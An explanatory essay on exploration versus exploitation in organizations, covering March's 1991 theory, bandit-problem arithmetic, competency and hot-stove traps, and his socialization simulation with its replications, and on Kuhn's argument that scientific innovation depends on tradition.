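# Exploration and exploitation in organizations, and tradition and innovation in science

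## What exploration, exploitation and scientific tradition mean

A research group with a fixed budget can spend it on improving the method it already knows or on trying another that may fail. Researchers who study organizations call the search for new possibilities exploration and the refinement and use of what already works exploitation, a term that implies no criticism here. Nearly every organization does some of both. Deciding how much of each to do is hard because time and money spent on one can't be spent on the other, and because nobody knows how useful a new method is until somebody has tried it.

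Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, saw a similar conflict in scientific work. Scientists have to commit to a research tradition to get much done, but some of the most famous advances came from people who broke with the tradition they had learned. Kuhn called this the essential tension.

### March's two words

James March, an organization theorist at Stanford, gave the contrast its usual form in management research. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) distinguished the exploration of new possibilities from the exploitation of old certainties. Exploration includes "search, variation, risk taking, experimentation, play, flexibility, discovery, innovation". Exploitation includes "refinement, choice, production, efficiency, selection, implementation, execution".

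The lists describe two groups of activities but do not strictly define them. They place choice and selection under exploitation, although choosing a risky project may look like exploration. The reason is probably the comparison with evolution, which March also draws, where variation produces the alternatives and selection keeps the good ones. On that reading, a laboratory that starts ten small pilot projects is exploring. When it ranks the results and puts its money into the best project, it is exploiting what it learned from the pilots.

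Returns from exploration are also less certain than returns from exploitation, arrive later, and tend to occur further from the people who did the work. March illustrates this by comparing basic research with product development.

March wrote that an organization that only explores puts resources into experimenting but gets few of the benefits. It ends up with many undeveloped ideas and little that it does distinctively well. An organization that only exploits is likely to settle into a "suboptimal stable equilibrium", a routine that is worse than others it could have found but that it has no pressing reason to leave. Both are therefore necessary, and March considered the balance between them a primary factor in whether an organization survives and prospers.

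Organizations often divide their resources between exploration and exploitation without explicitly deciding how. March distinguished explicit choices, such as a calculated decision between two investments, from implicit ones, which are made through the way an organization sets targets, looks for solutions and rewards staff. For example, a laboratory that promotes people for the number of papers they publish each year has in effect chosen a mix of safe and risky projects, even if its director never thought about it. Individual researchers, laboratories and whole fields all face this choice, and a mix that suits one may not suit the others.

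Later writers have narrowed the meaning of these terms somewhat. Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting James March (1991)*, reported that March's article had more than 20,000 citations on Google Scholar. They searched 1,587 abstracts of citing papers for the terms on March's two lists, and exploration terms made up 73% of the uses. "Innovation" was by far the most common of these, while "play", "variation" and "risk-taking" hardly appeared. They also found that the literature had shifted from March's subject, how organizations learn, toward innovation and firm performance. "Innovation" usually refers to something that worked, whereas March's exploration also includes attempts that failed.

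### Kuhn's normal science, paradigms and revolutions

Most of Kuhn's vocabulary comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962). He used "normal science" for research based on past achievements that a scientific community accepts, for a time, as the foundation for its further work. Most scientists spend almost all their time on it. He called these achievements paradigms if they were impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. The word also covers the framework of theory, method and instruments that a community builds on such an achievement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm supplies scientists with puzzles and the tools for solving them. When especially worrying puzzles (anomalies) resist solution and scientists lose confidence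 that the paradigm can handle them, the field is in crisis. A scientific revolution occurs if a rival then replaces the paradigm.

The study of light shows the sequence. In the eighteenth century physicists followed Newton's *Opticks* and thought light was made of material particles, so they looked for the pressure those particles should exert on solid bodies. In the nineteenth century, after the work of Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel, textbooks taught that light was a wave, and the early wave theorists had no reason to look for such pressure. Early in the twentieth century Planck, Einstein and others replaced that view with the view that light consists of photons. Each change altered both what physicists believed and which experiments seemed worth doing.

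Before Newton there was no agreed view of light. Several schools competed, and each writer on optics felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Kuhn granted that these people were scientists but called the net result of their work "something less than science". In Kuhn's account, a shared tradition lets scientists stop arguing about first principles and get on with detailed work. He described revolutions as the "tradition-shattering complements to the tradition-bound activity of normal science".

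Kuhn's essay "The Essential Tension", which gave the tension its name, is older than the book. He wrote it for a 1959 conference at the University of Utah on identifying creative scientific talent, three decades before March's article, and argued that innovation in science depends on tradition.

### A known option against an unknown one

Statisticians have studied a simplified problem that gives a way to calculate how much exploring is worth, which March's lists and Kuhn's history do not. They call it a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces two machines, does not know which pays better, and can find out only by playing.

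*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) describes the standard version of the problem. Patients arrive one at a time, and a doctor gives each of them one of two treatments, C (for "control") or D (for "discovery"), which either works or fails. The aim is to get as many successes as possible, on average, from a fixed number of patients. William Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, first stated the problem in 1933. It proved very hard, and the mathematician Peter Whittle recalled that it exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War.

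The problem is much easier if one option is already understood and a single trial shows how well the other works. Suppose a group's known method yields 5 units of useful results per period. A new method yields 10 units per period if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and the group estimates a 0.3 chance that it works. After trying the new method for one period, the group knows whether it works and can keep it or return to the old one.

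If the group stays with the known method for T periods, it gets 5T. If it tries the new method first, its expected yield in that first period is 0.3 × 10 = 3. In each of the remaining T − 1 periods it uses whichever method has turned out better. That means 10 with probability 0.3 and 5 with probability 0.7, or 6.5 on average. The total is

3 + 6.5(T − 1) = 6.5T − 3.5.

| Periods (T) | Stay with the known method | Try the new one first | Gain from trying |
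|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 29 | 4 |
| 10 | 50 | 61.5 | 11.5 |

Trying is worthwhile if there are at least three periods. In the first period, the group expects 3 units from the trial instead of the 5 it could have had, a loss of 2. The trial also has a 0.3 chance of gaining 5 extra units in every later period, an expected gain of 1.5 per period. It therefore takes two later periods for the expected gain to exceed the loss.

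More generally, if the known method yields s, the new one yields h with probability p and otherwise nothing, and h is larger than s, then trying is worthwhile when

(T − 1) × p(h − s) > s − ph.

A trial with a low chance of success therefore takes longer to produce a net gain. If the chance of success is 0.1 and everything else is unchanged, the group loses 4 on the trial and gains only 0.5 in each later period, so it needs ten periods to come out ahead.

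So a shorter horizon lowers the value of exploring. In the last period that value is zero, because there is no later choice for the information to improve. Psychologists use this fact in the Horizon Task, an experiment in which people choose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* describes a version in which players have either one choice to make or six. Only players with six choices can use what they learn from an early one, so the difference in behaviour between the two conditions measures exploration.

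The right choice also depends on whose horizon it is. A laboratory with ten periods ahead of it should try the new method, but a researcher who will leave after two periods, and who cares only about results up to then, should not.

Over ten periods, a group that tries the new method has a 70% chance of ending with 45 units, which is less than the 50 it would have had by keeping the old method, and a 30% chance of ending with 100. Exploring is the right decision here because it yields more on average, but most groups that explore will end with less than if they hadn't.

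The new method is worth trying because its yield is uncertain, and the group can keep the method if it does well or drop it if it doesn't. Its expected first-period yield is only 3, and a method certain to yield 3 would never be worth trying. Yu (2011), in *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions*, proved more generally that, for a broad class of bandit problems, when two options have the same expected immediate payoff, the one about which less is known is more desirable.

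### What the example leaves out

Real trials are noisy. A good method can fail the first time because somebody set it up badly, and a poor one can succeed by luck. The group then has to decide whether to start and how many trials to run, and it has to work out the best policy backwards from the final period. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* states that finding the optimal choices is computationally intractable in most cases. For problems with two options and success-or-failure results, Jacko showed that computers can exactly solve much larger problems than researchers commonly believed.

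Noise can also cause good ideas to be lost even when nobody is timid or foolish. *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits* (Berry and Fristedt, 1979) studies the choice between a known option and one that gives noisy results. Under fairly general conditions, which include a fixed number of equally important periods, a person who has correctly gone back to the known option should stay there, because using it teaches them nothing new while the number of remaining periods shrinks. So someone who reasons perfectly can drop a superior method after a run of bad luck and never return to it.

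The example also assumes that the options don't change. March pointed out that new alternatives may appear and that the returns on existing ones may shift. Such changes can strengthen or weaken the case for exploring. If the known method could drop from 5 to 2 next year, the group would have more reason to learn about its alternatives now. But if the new method's yield could change just as easily, the result of a trial would go out of date sooner and be less useful.

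March's remaining complication is that returns may depend on what other people choose. Suppose a second group faces the same two methods and publishes whatever it finds. If the second group runs the trial, the first can use its known method for one period, read the result, and then pick the better method, for an expected total of 6.5T − 1.5. This is 2 units more than it would expect from running the trial itself, because it avoids the lower expected return during the trial. Each group would therefore prefer that the other go first, but if both wait, neither learns which method is better.

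AI companies face the choice between exploration and exploitation with large sums of money at stake. They can spend it on enlarging the kinds of systems they already know how to build, which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called "a very low-risk way of investing your resources" in an interview quoted by Calcalist. Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI in January 2026 to pursue riskier research, said that the major AI companies were all optimizing the same underlying technology, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*.

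## Why organizations that learn from experience stop exploring

Unlike the group in the bandit example, organizations rarely know their odds, so they usually can't calculate whether a trial is worthwhile. Most of them instead do more of what went well and less of what went badly. March argued that an organization that learns this way tends to stop exploring as it improves, and that this can eventually ruin it.

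### Why feedback favours exploitation

Suppose a laboratory spends half its money on improving a test it already sells and half on looking for a new one. The improvements show up in next month's error rates. The search may produce nothing for three years, and if it then succeeds, most of the benefit may go to another department. If it fails, nobody can be sure whether the idea was bad or just poorly carried out. After a year, the director has clear evidence about the improvements and hardly any about the search. A director who moves money toward whatever has shown results will move it to the existing test, even if the search is worth more in the long run.

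March first argues that people who learn from results get better at exploiting sooner than at exploring, because the returns to exploration are uncertain and remote.

Practice then widens the gap, because the more time the laboratory's staff spend on the existing test, the better they become at it and the more they achieve with each further hour. March treated performance as depending on both an activity's potential and the organization's current competence at it. An activity with less potential can therefore keep outperforming a more promising one if people have had more practice at it. The effect can also spread to partners and customers who have built their own work around the existing method.

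The last premise is that an organization needs some exploration to do well in the long run. If so, the learning that improves results each year also reduces the exploration that later results depend on. This can happen even if nobody involved is timid or lazy. March did see forces that counteract this decline, including competition in which only the front-runner wins.

Exploitation can do worse than exploration even in the near term, although March assumed that it does better. In *Near-Term Liability of Exploitation*, Fang and Levinthal (2009) found this for problems that people solve in a series of stages rather than by repeating one choice. It happens because people's beliefs capture only part of the problem. In such cases, quick feedback would presumably push people toward exploring. March's argument fits best where people repeatedly make the same kind of choice and soon see the result.

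### Competency traps

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, had already given the name "competency trap" to the part of the argument about practice. An organization gets good results with an inferior procedure, so it builds up experience with that procedure and never gets enough experience with a superior one to make it rewarding.

Studies of aircraft production give an idea of how large the effect of practice can be. The labour needed to build an airframe fell as a manufacturer built more of them, roughly according to

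Cₙ = C₁ × n^(−a),

where C₁ is the labour cost of the first airframe, Cₙ the cost of the nth, and a is a constant.

This produces a trap. Suppose a has a value at which every doubling of output cuts the unit cost by a fifth. The first unit costs 100 with the old method and 80 with the new one, so the new method is cheaper at any equal level of experience, but the organization has more experience with the old one.

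| Units already built the old way | Cost of the next unit, old method | Cost of the first unit, new method | New-method units needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | none |
| 8 | 49 | 80 | 8 |
| 64 | 26 | 80 | 64 |

A factory that switches after eight units pays 80 for the next unit, which it could have made for 49 with the old method. It then has to build eight units with the new method before a unit costs no more than it would have without the switch. If it switches after 64 units, it has to build 64. Delay makes the switch harder, even though the new method is always the better one to have learned.

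An organization can escape the trap if the new method has enough more potential than the old one. If the new method's first unit cost 40, the factory that has already made eight units would gain immediately. Levitt and March also noted that fast learning has opposite effects. People who quickly become good at a new procedure are less likely to give up on it, but an organization that quickly settles on whichever procedure looks best is more likely to fall into the trap.

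The standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine are familiar examples, but such cases are hard to prove because nobody knows how well the neglected alternatives would have done with as much practice. The Ford Motor Company illustrates the danger of specializing more directly. Levinthal and March (1993) wrote in *The Myopia of Learning* that Ford drove down the cost of making its Model T, but found the change to the Model A extraordinarily difficult and had to close the factory for a considerable time.

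### Success traps and failure traps

Levinthal and March extended the argument beyond practice. They wrote that organizations that learn from experience tend to neglect the long run, failures, and the interests of any larger system they belong to.

Organizations can neglect the long run even when everyone in them is adapting well. If staff at one level solve a problem, they remove the pressure to solve it at another. Levinthal and March gave the example of an arms manufacturer that responds to a shrinking US military budget by finding foreign buyers. Sales hold up, and the company can put off asking whether it needs a new strategy.

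Organizations neglect the larger system because they copy one another. Like the two groups that each wait for the other to run the trial, they may all prefer to imitate others' discoveries, and the whole industry then explores too little.

People seldom fail once they settle into work they're good at, so they may expect to succeed just as often elsewhere. Organizations also promote people who have succeeded, some of them by luck, and these people then underestimate risks. This overconfidence encourages exploration, and Levinthal and March thought it could partly offset the caution that success otherwise brings. Ordinary experience hardly ever includes very rare events, so people who work on nuclear safety are likely to become overconfident that they can prevent a disaster, while scientists are likely to underestimate their chance of a major discovery.

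Levinthal and March used the term "success trap" for cases where exploitation drives out exploration. An organization that meets its targets has no reason to search for alternatives. They added that rapid turnover among decision makers makes the trap worse by shortening their horizons. Raising the targets quickly can break the trap, and so can false reports that exploration yields good results.

In a failure trap, by contrast, an organization explores too much. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones usually perform poorly until people have learned to use them. People also lower their expectations more slowly than they raise them. An organization that has just dropped one disappointing idea therefore judges the next against a high standard and drops it before anyone has learned to use it. It keeps trying new ideas without benefiting from any of them. An exceptionally good idea can end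 the cycle, as can a quick fall in expectations, which may happen if all comparable organizations have also been failing.

Levinthal and March thought the success trap was the more common problem. Based on a model of organizational learning, *Great Vessels Take a Long Time to Mature* proposes that early success can harm an organization more than later success, because skill at exploring takes a long time to develop.

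### The hot stove effect

Learning from experience can also drive people away from good options even when practice makes no difference. Mark Twain wrote about a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and never sat on any stove lid again, even a cold one. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) use "hot stove effect" to mean a bias against options that at first look worse than they are.

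Suppose one option yields 2 or −1 with equal chance, and the alternative always yields 0. The uncertain option is better, since it averages 0.5. But a learner who tries it once and quits after a bad result will abandon it half the time, and will then never collect the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

A learner who keeps judging the option after a good start does even worse. Say this learner stays only as long as the option's running total is at least 0, which is what the alternative would have paid. Let x be the chance that the total ever falls 1 below its present level. Either the next trial loses 1, with chance 1/2, or it gains 2 and the total then has to fall by 3, which has chance x³. So

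x = 1/2 + x³/2,

and the solution that applies is about 0.62. Given enough time, 62% of such learners drop the better option.

Learners tend to correct their overestimates. Someone who gets lucky with a poor option tries it again and finds out that it's poor, but someone who is unlucky with a good option doesn't go back. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) illustrates this with restaurants. People return to the ones they liked and avoid those where they had a bad meal, so they're more likely to discover that they overrated a place than that they underrated it.

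A learner would never abandon an option in this way if it yielded exactly 0.5 every time. The bias is against options whose results vary, which usually include new methods. As *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* points out, people can end up avoiding risk like this even if they don't dislike risk itself. An observer could easily mistake this avoidance for a cautious temperament.

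Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even when people choose an option less often because they have a low opinion of it, rather than abandoning it completely. Denrell also showed that most learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability will underestimate an option's value. This fits Berry and Fristedt's finding that someone who reasons perfectly can drop a superior method for good.

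Some ways of learning make the effect worse. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* examines a standard model of trial-and-error learning, in which learners get stuck with the safe option if they weigh recent results heavily or if they very consistently pick whatever currently looks best. Information about the options they didn't choose can help. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* lists such feedback among the factors that affect how likely the effect is. An organization that can watch somebody else try the method it dropped has a chance to correct its mistake.

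The hot stove effect is better established as a consequence of certain ways of learning than as a general fact about people. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, notes that earlier experiments led to mixed conclusions about how well the effect describes people's behaviour. Teodorescu and Erev, in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, had people choose repeatedly between a familiar option and a new one, and found that they sometimes explored too little and sometimes too much. People responded strongly to the most frequent result of exploring. That would make them explore too little where most new options disappoint and a few turn out very well, which is probably the usual situation in research.

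Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but has a drawback. In the example above, a learner who commits to ten trials before judging will wrongly drop the better option only about 17% of the time. But a learner who commits to ten trials of an option that yields 1 or −2 with equal chance loses 5 units on average.

### March's simulation of mutual learning

Slow learning also protects exploration in March's best-known model, but for a different reason. In this computer simulation, an organization teaches its members a set of shared beliefs, called the organizational code, and updates the code from the members' own beliefs.

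The simulated reality has 30 dimensions, which can be thought of as yes-or-no facts, each set at random to 1 or −1. Each of the 50 members starts with a random belief about every fact, either 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion, so on average their beliefs are right as often as they are wrong. The code starts at 0 on every fact.

Each period has two parts, which happen at the same time:

1. Members learn from the code. Wherever the code has a position and a member's belief differs from it, the member adopts the code's position with probability p₁, the socialization rate.
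2. The organization updates the code. It picks out the members who know more than the code does and takes the majority view among them on each fact. If the code differs from that majority, it may change to match.

The chance that the code changes is 1 − (1 − p₂)^k, where p₂ is the code's learning rate and k is the size of the majority. To get k, subtract the number of better-informed members who match the code from the number who differ from it. For example, if p₂ is 0.5 and four out of five better-informed members differ from the code, k is 3 and the chance is 0.875.

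Members don't learn directly from each other, and nobody checks a belief against reality. Knowledge can still grow, because the members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code's are right more often than average, and the organization passes their majority view on to everyone. March ran the simulation 80 times at each setting and averaged the results.

As long as reality and the membership stay the same, the members and the code eventually agree on every fact, rightly or wrongly. Their beliefs then stop changing, so the organization's knowledge is limited to what they have got right by that point.

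The organizations got the most right when members learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from members. An individual member gains by conforming, because the code is consistently closer to reality than the average member is. But the organization can improve its code only by learning from people who disagree with it. If everyone conforms quickly, the useful disagreements disappear before the organization has learned from them. Fast socialization also brings the organization to its final state sooner, so an organization that needs answers soon might still prefer it.

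March then mixed fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) with slow ones (p₁ = 0.1). For any given average learning rate, the mixed organization ended up with more knowledge than one in which everyone learned at the same rate.

After 20 periods, the slow learners had contributed a disproportionate share of the improvement in the code, while the fast learners had gained a disproportionate share of the knowledge. Fast learners benefited from having slow ones around, but not the reverse. If people choose their own speed, each does better by conforming quickly, and the organization may end up with too few slow learners. Levinthal and March describe this conflict in terms of careers, in which people get ahead by learning the code as fast as they can.

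### Turnover and a changing world

New people are another source of disagreement. In March's model, each member has some chance of leaving every period and being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. This turnover always lowers the average member's knowledge, because newcomers know less than the people they replace. It also makes the code less accurate when socialization is slow. When socialization is fast, moderate turnover makes the code more accurate, because the code already contains most of what long-serving members know, while newcomers are occasionally right about something it has wrong.

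Turnover matters more when the world changes, a condition March called turbulence. In one set of runs, every fact had a 2% chance of flipping in each period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose to a moderate level and then fell to chance level, because members and code had converged and could no longer respond to changes. On a scale where 1 means being right about everything and 0 means doing no better than guessing, flips at this rate reduce the expected score of a fixed set of beliefs by 4% per period, or by half about every 17 periods. With 10% turnover per period, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge throughout.

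March concluded that the growth of knowledge may depend on "an influx of the naive and ignorant". But the newcomers in the simulation had random beliefs, and March warned that turnover would be much less useful if the people hired already shared the organization's beliefs. Members also have a reason to resist their own turnover, because in a changing world an individual does best with a permanent job in an organization where other people come and go.

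### One correct dissenter

March's results came from simulation, which doesn't always show why a result holds. *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (Jo, 2024) reduces the model until it can be solved exactly. The reduced model has a single fact, and the code and all but one of the members hold a false belief about it.

In each period the dissenter conforms with probability p, and the organization corrects its code with probability q as long as a dissenter is there to learn from. There are three possibilities:

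- The organization corrects the code, with probability q. Everyone will eventually follow the code, so the truth wins, even if the dissenter happened to conform in the same period.
- The code stays wrong and the dissenter conforms, with probability p(1 − q). Nobody now holds the correct belief, and the organization stays wrong forever.
- Neither happens, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and the next period begins from the same position.

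Periods of the last kind only delay the outcome. The chance that the truth wins is therefore its share of the two ways in which the race can end:

q / (q + p(1 − q)) = q / (p + q − pq).

| | Dissenter conforms at p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code learns at q = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| q = 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

With q at 0.5, raising the socialization rate from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the organization's chance of discovering the truth from 0.91 to 0.53. Jo explains that fast socialization doesn't make up for this elsewhere, because when the code is right, the truth would also spread under slow socialization, only later. But fast socialization can eliminate the organization's only correct belief when the code is wrong.

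The formula does not depend on how many people are wrong. This simplifies the mathematics but is unrealistic, since a lone dissenter in a real organization usually has to hold out against colleagues as well as official policy.

Jo also solved the case of two correct dissenters, which helps explain why mixed organizations did better. With q still at 0.5, the formula gives the truth a 0.76 chance of winning if both dissenters conform at a rate of 0.5. If one conforms at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the average rate is the same but the chance is 0.91. The slow dissenter alone would have given almost the same chance, so nearly all the benefit of the mixture comes from having one person who takes a long time to persuade.

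Jo worked out the best turnover rate for a one-member organization in a changing world, with p and q both at 0.5. If reality has a 1% chance of being redrawn each period, the best turnover rate is about 11% per period. If the chance is 10%, it's about 26%. Even at these rates, the member's belief is right 81% of the time in the calmer world and only 61% in the more turbulent one, compared with 50% for guessing.

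The simplified model differs from March's in one respect. Jo's formula always gives a better result when the code learns faster, whereas in March's simulation a slower-learning code did better if socialization was fast. This is probably because the simplified model has only one fact, and Jo's dissenter is right about it. In March's model, a member can know more than the code overall and still be wrong about a particular fact, so an organization that quickly copies such members also copies their errors.

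### What the model takes for granted

Oddly, nobody in the model observes reality, yet the organization can tell which members know more than the code. Presumably it sees how well people perform overall but doesn't know which of their beliefs are responsible. A company might know which of its sales teams sells the most without knowing why. In work where success takes ten years to show, or where managers rate people by how far they agree with existing policy, the organization may not have even this information. The case for slow socialization is then much weaker, because preserving disagreement is of little use if nobody can tell which dissenters are right.

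*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (Rodan, 2005) tested how much depends on this assumption. Rodan, who had been given the original program by March, changed how the organization chose the members whose views went into the code. When it sometimes chose them by seniority, it learned only slightly less in a stable world, where longer-serving members do know more. In a changing world, it learned steadily less as seniority counted for more. When it chose only by seniority, it couldn't learn at all, even in a stable world. Judging people by their whole record, with old results counting as much as new ones, had the same effect. So the organization needs fairly recent evidence about who is right.

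Exploration is also very limited in March's version, because members differ in what they believe but never try anything out. Rodan let them experiment by occasionally changing a belief at random, and compared three policies: experimenting on anything, only on questions where the code had no position, or only on questions where the member had no opinion. Unrestricted experiments worked best, as long as there weren't too many of them. In a changing world, they were the only kind that kept the organization learning. The restricted kinds did little because the code soon had a position on nearly everything. With fast socialization in a stable world, the rule against questioning the code allowed only about one in 150 attempted experiments. It also directed everyone to the same open questions and left settled ones untested, including those settled wrongly.

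Other researchers checked whether March's program did what the article described. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, argued for rebuilding such models from the published text without looking at the original code. Chanda (2021), in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary*, reports that when they tried this with March's model, they couldn't reproduce the published graphs. After obtaining the program from March, they found three features that the article either left out or described differently. Removing these features made March's theoretical findings stronger. Chanda also reports that Chanda, Ray and McKelvey reversed one important result in 2018 by allowing for a lower level of collective human capital. Earlier, in 2010, Fang, Lee and Schilling had modified the model by dividing the organization into isolated subgroups.

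Rodan's results on turnover change the practical advice most. The best turnover rate in a stable world was around 1% per period. Averaged over the socialization rates tested, turnover at the best rate raised knowledge by 8% in a stable world and 42% in a changing one. Slow socialization was better at very low turnover, as March had found, but organizations with fast socialization knew more when turnover was above about 3% in the stable world and about 10% in the changing one. Fast training does harm when it removes differences in belief that nothing replaces, but an organization that regularly takes in people with different beliefs can train them quickly and still learn from the next arrivals.

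## Kuhn's argument that innovation in science depends on tradition

In March's simulation, an organization improves its shared beliefs by learning from members who haven't yet adopted them. Kuhn, by contrast, thought that change in a mature science usually starts with someone who has absorbed the field's beliefs thoroughly enough to tell when something is wrong with them.

Kuhn made this argument at the 1959 Utah conference on scientific talent. Nye (2016), in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves*, describes the conference as one of many American efforts to promote scientific creativity after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The usual view there was that creative scientists clear their minds of prejudice and practise "divergent thinking", striking out in new directions instead of accepting the standard answer. Kuhn agreed that science needs divergent thinking, but he thought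 it needs "convergent thinking" just as much, meaning work that stays within what the profession already accepts. Since the two conflict, he expected the best scientists to live with a good deal of strain.

### The argument

Kuhn didn't number his premises, but they come down to these:

1. The problems of a mature science are hard puzzles, and people spend years on them only if they feel sure that a solution exists.
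2. Only a theory they trust can make them feel sure.
3. Almost every project turns up results that don't quite fit the theory, and a scientist who followed up all of them would never finish anything.
4. A misfit deserves serious attention when it conflicts with something central to the theory. To recognize such a conflict, a scientist has to know in detail what the theory predicts.

Kuhn concluded that scientists normally have to work for a long time with a commitment to a theory before they can break with it fruitfully. As they try to make the theory fit nature in ever finer detail, they will eventually find the places where it doesn't fit.

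Kuhn gave an example of an ordinary puzzle in a later paper, printed in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), a volume that grew out of a 1965 debate in London about his work. A chemist guesses that an unknown sample contains a rare-earth salt and runs tests to check. If the guess is wrong, other chemists will doubt the chemist's skill but not chemical theory.

Kuhn's Utah argument is about basic research. He thought inventors and applied scientists, who work on problems set by practical needs, might require a different temperament.

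### Textbooks and the history of optics

Kuhn's first evidence was the way scientists learn their trade. Students of physics or chemistry work almost entirely from textbooks until they begin their own research. The books present solved problems and then ask students to solve very similar ones. Students rarely read the original works or hear much about the theories that earlier scientists defended. Kuhn called this a "dogmatic initiation in a pre-established tradition". The fields that teach this way have produced some of the most far-reaching innovations, even though it looks like a poor way to train innovators.

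This shows that rigid training doesn't prevent innovation, but not that it helps, because the fields with the strictest textbooks also tend to have good instruments and many solved problems. Separating these effects would require comparing students who had learned the same science in different ways, and Kuhn had no such comparison.

His other evidence was the history of optics, where the schools that competed before Newton dated back to antiquity. Followers of Epicurus took light to be particles that leave visible objects. Aristotelians took it to be a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and Platonists thought that something also leaves the eye. Each school emphasized the observations its own theory explained best. Able people worked on light for some two thousand years without settling what it was. After Newton's *Opticks*, physicists had a theory they could take for granted,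 and Kuhn thought the subject then advanced much faster.

The timing fits equally well whether consensus caused progress or progress caused consensus. Physicists may have stopped arguing because Newton had given them a theory that worked better than its rivals. Since the theory and the agreement arrived together, we can't separate their effects in this case.

A comparison within optics has the same difficulty. Kuhn noted that geometrical optics, which deals with the paths of light rays and not with what light is, had already turned from arguments about fundamentals to puzzle solving in Hellenistic times. So it reached consensus many centuries before the study of what light is, and made steadier progress. But the paths of rays are also much easier to get right than the nature of light.

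In his reply to critics in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, Kuhn argued that a field matures when it has a theory that meets four conditions. First, the theory yields concrete predictions. Second, these predictions consistently succeed for some interesting class of phenomena. Third, the theory justifies the methods of prediction, explains why their success is limited and suggests how to improve them. Fourth, improving them is difficult enough to challenge very talented people. Ptolemaic astronomers met the second condition because they could always predict the positions of the planets within known limits of error, whereas astrologers could hardly ever tell in advance which of their predictions would come true.

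On Kuhn's account, a field has some success before it reaches consensus, and the consensus then frees people for detailed work, which brings further success. He therefore rejected the idea that a field could become a science by first deciding to agree. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, a former colleague of Kuhn's at Berkeley, reported that several social scientists had drawn this lesson from Kuhn's book and wanted to restrict criticism and reduce the number of general theories to one. Kuhn replied that they had badly misunderstood him. He had no recipe for turning an immature field into a mature one, and thought its members would have to wait and keep working.

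### How well the premises hold

People sometimes attempt hard problems without any assurance of a solution, as the early writers on light did for centuries. The premise is more plausible in a weaker form, that assurance makes more people willing to spend longer on a problem. The bandit example is similar, since a trial with a better chance of success produces a reward sooner.

Researchers may not need a theory to give them assurance. Margaret Masterman, a critic who largely sided with Kuhn and worked in computer science, argued that a paradigm is basically a concrete device for solving puzzles and can work before any theory exists. A solved problem similar to a new one may give a researcher enough confidence to start.

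Another problem is that the premises support commitment by individual scientists, but not the consensus across a field that Kuhn wanted to defend. A scientist who needs confidence in a theory doesn't need everyone else in the field to share it, and two rival schools can each give their own members all the confidence they require. Kuhn's case for consensus relied instead on the effort that rival schools lose in arguing about first principles. That loss is real, but a field might still be better off with rival schools if they expose each other's mistakes.

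The premise about misfits has the best support. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers who trusted Newton's theory looked for another planet and found Neptune. Feyerabend, a critic of normal science, supplied another case. The physicist D. C. Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment, an attempt to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and got results that seemed to contradict relativity. Nobody explained them satisfactorily for about 25 years, and physicists who gave up relativity in the meantime would have made a mistake.

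It's hard to know which misfits are central while the work is still going on, and historians have the same trouble afterwards. The philosopher John Watkins pointed out that Newton's theory contradicted Kepler's laws of planetary motion, although astronomers had been happy with those laws. Kuhn answered that the crisis before Newton was in mechanics, where scientists had been in difficulty since the acceptance of Copernicus. He may well have been right, but a historian who can choose afterwards which group of scientists to examine will usually find one that was in trouble. This makes it difficult to refute the claim that crises precede revolutions.

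### The case of quantum theory

Kuhn knew the early history of quantum theory well and thought it the clearest example of what normal science can lead to. In his account, Niels Bohr was trying to improve a calculation of how much energy charged particles lose as they pass through matter, not to reform physics, when he discovered that Rutherford's model of the atom was mechanically unstable. Bohr's attempt to repair the model led to his own model of 1913.

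Physicists then used the new ideas with great success, although they knew these were inconsistent with the rest of physics. By 1922 this work had isolated three problems that they could not solve: the helium atom, the scattering of light known as dispersion, and an anomaly in how magnetic fields split spectral lines. Many physicists responded by trying wilder theories on these problems. Work on two of them led to matrix mechanics, the first version of modern quantum mechanics, within about three years.

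The first version of quantum mechanics came through ordinary puzzle solving, which matches Kuhn's argument closely. The second, wave mechanics, matches it less well because it depended on someone who kept doubting the foundations of physics while nearly everyone else was successfully building on them. According to Kuhn, wave mechanics came out of an inconsistency that Max Planck had introduced into physics in 1900. Most physicists stopped worrying about it after 1911, and for more than a decade Einstein was the only physicist of note who kept looking for a consistent theory. Kuhn wrote that without Einstein's persistence, the wave equation would not have appeared when and as it did.

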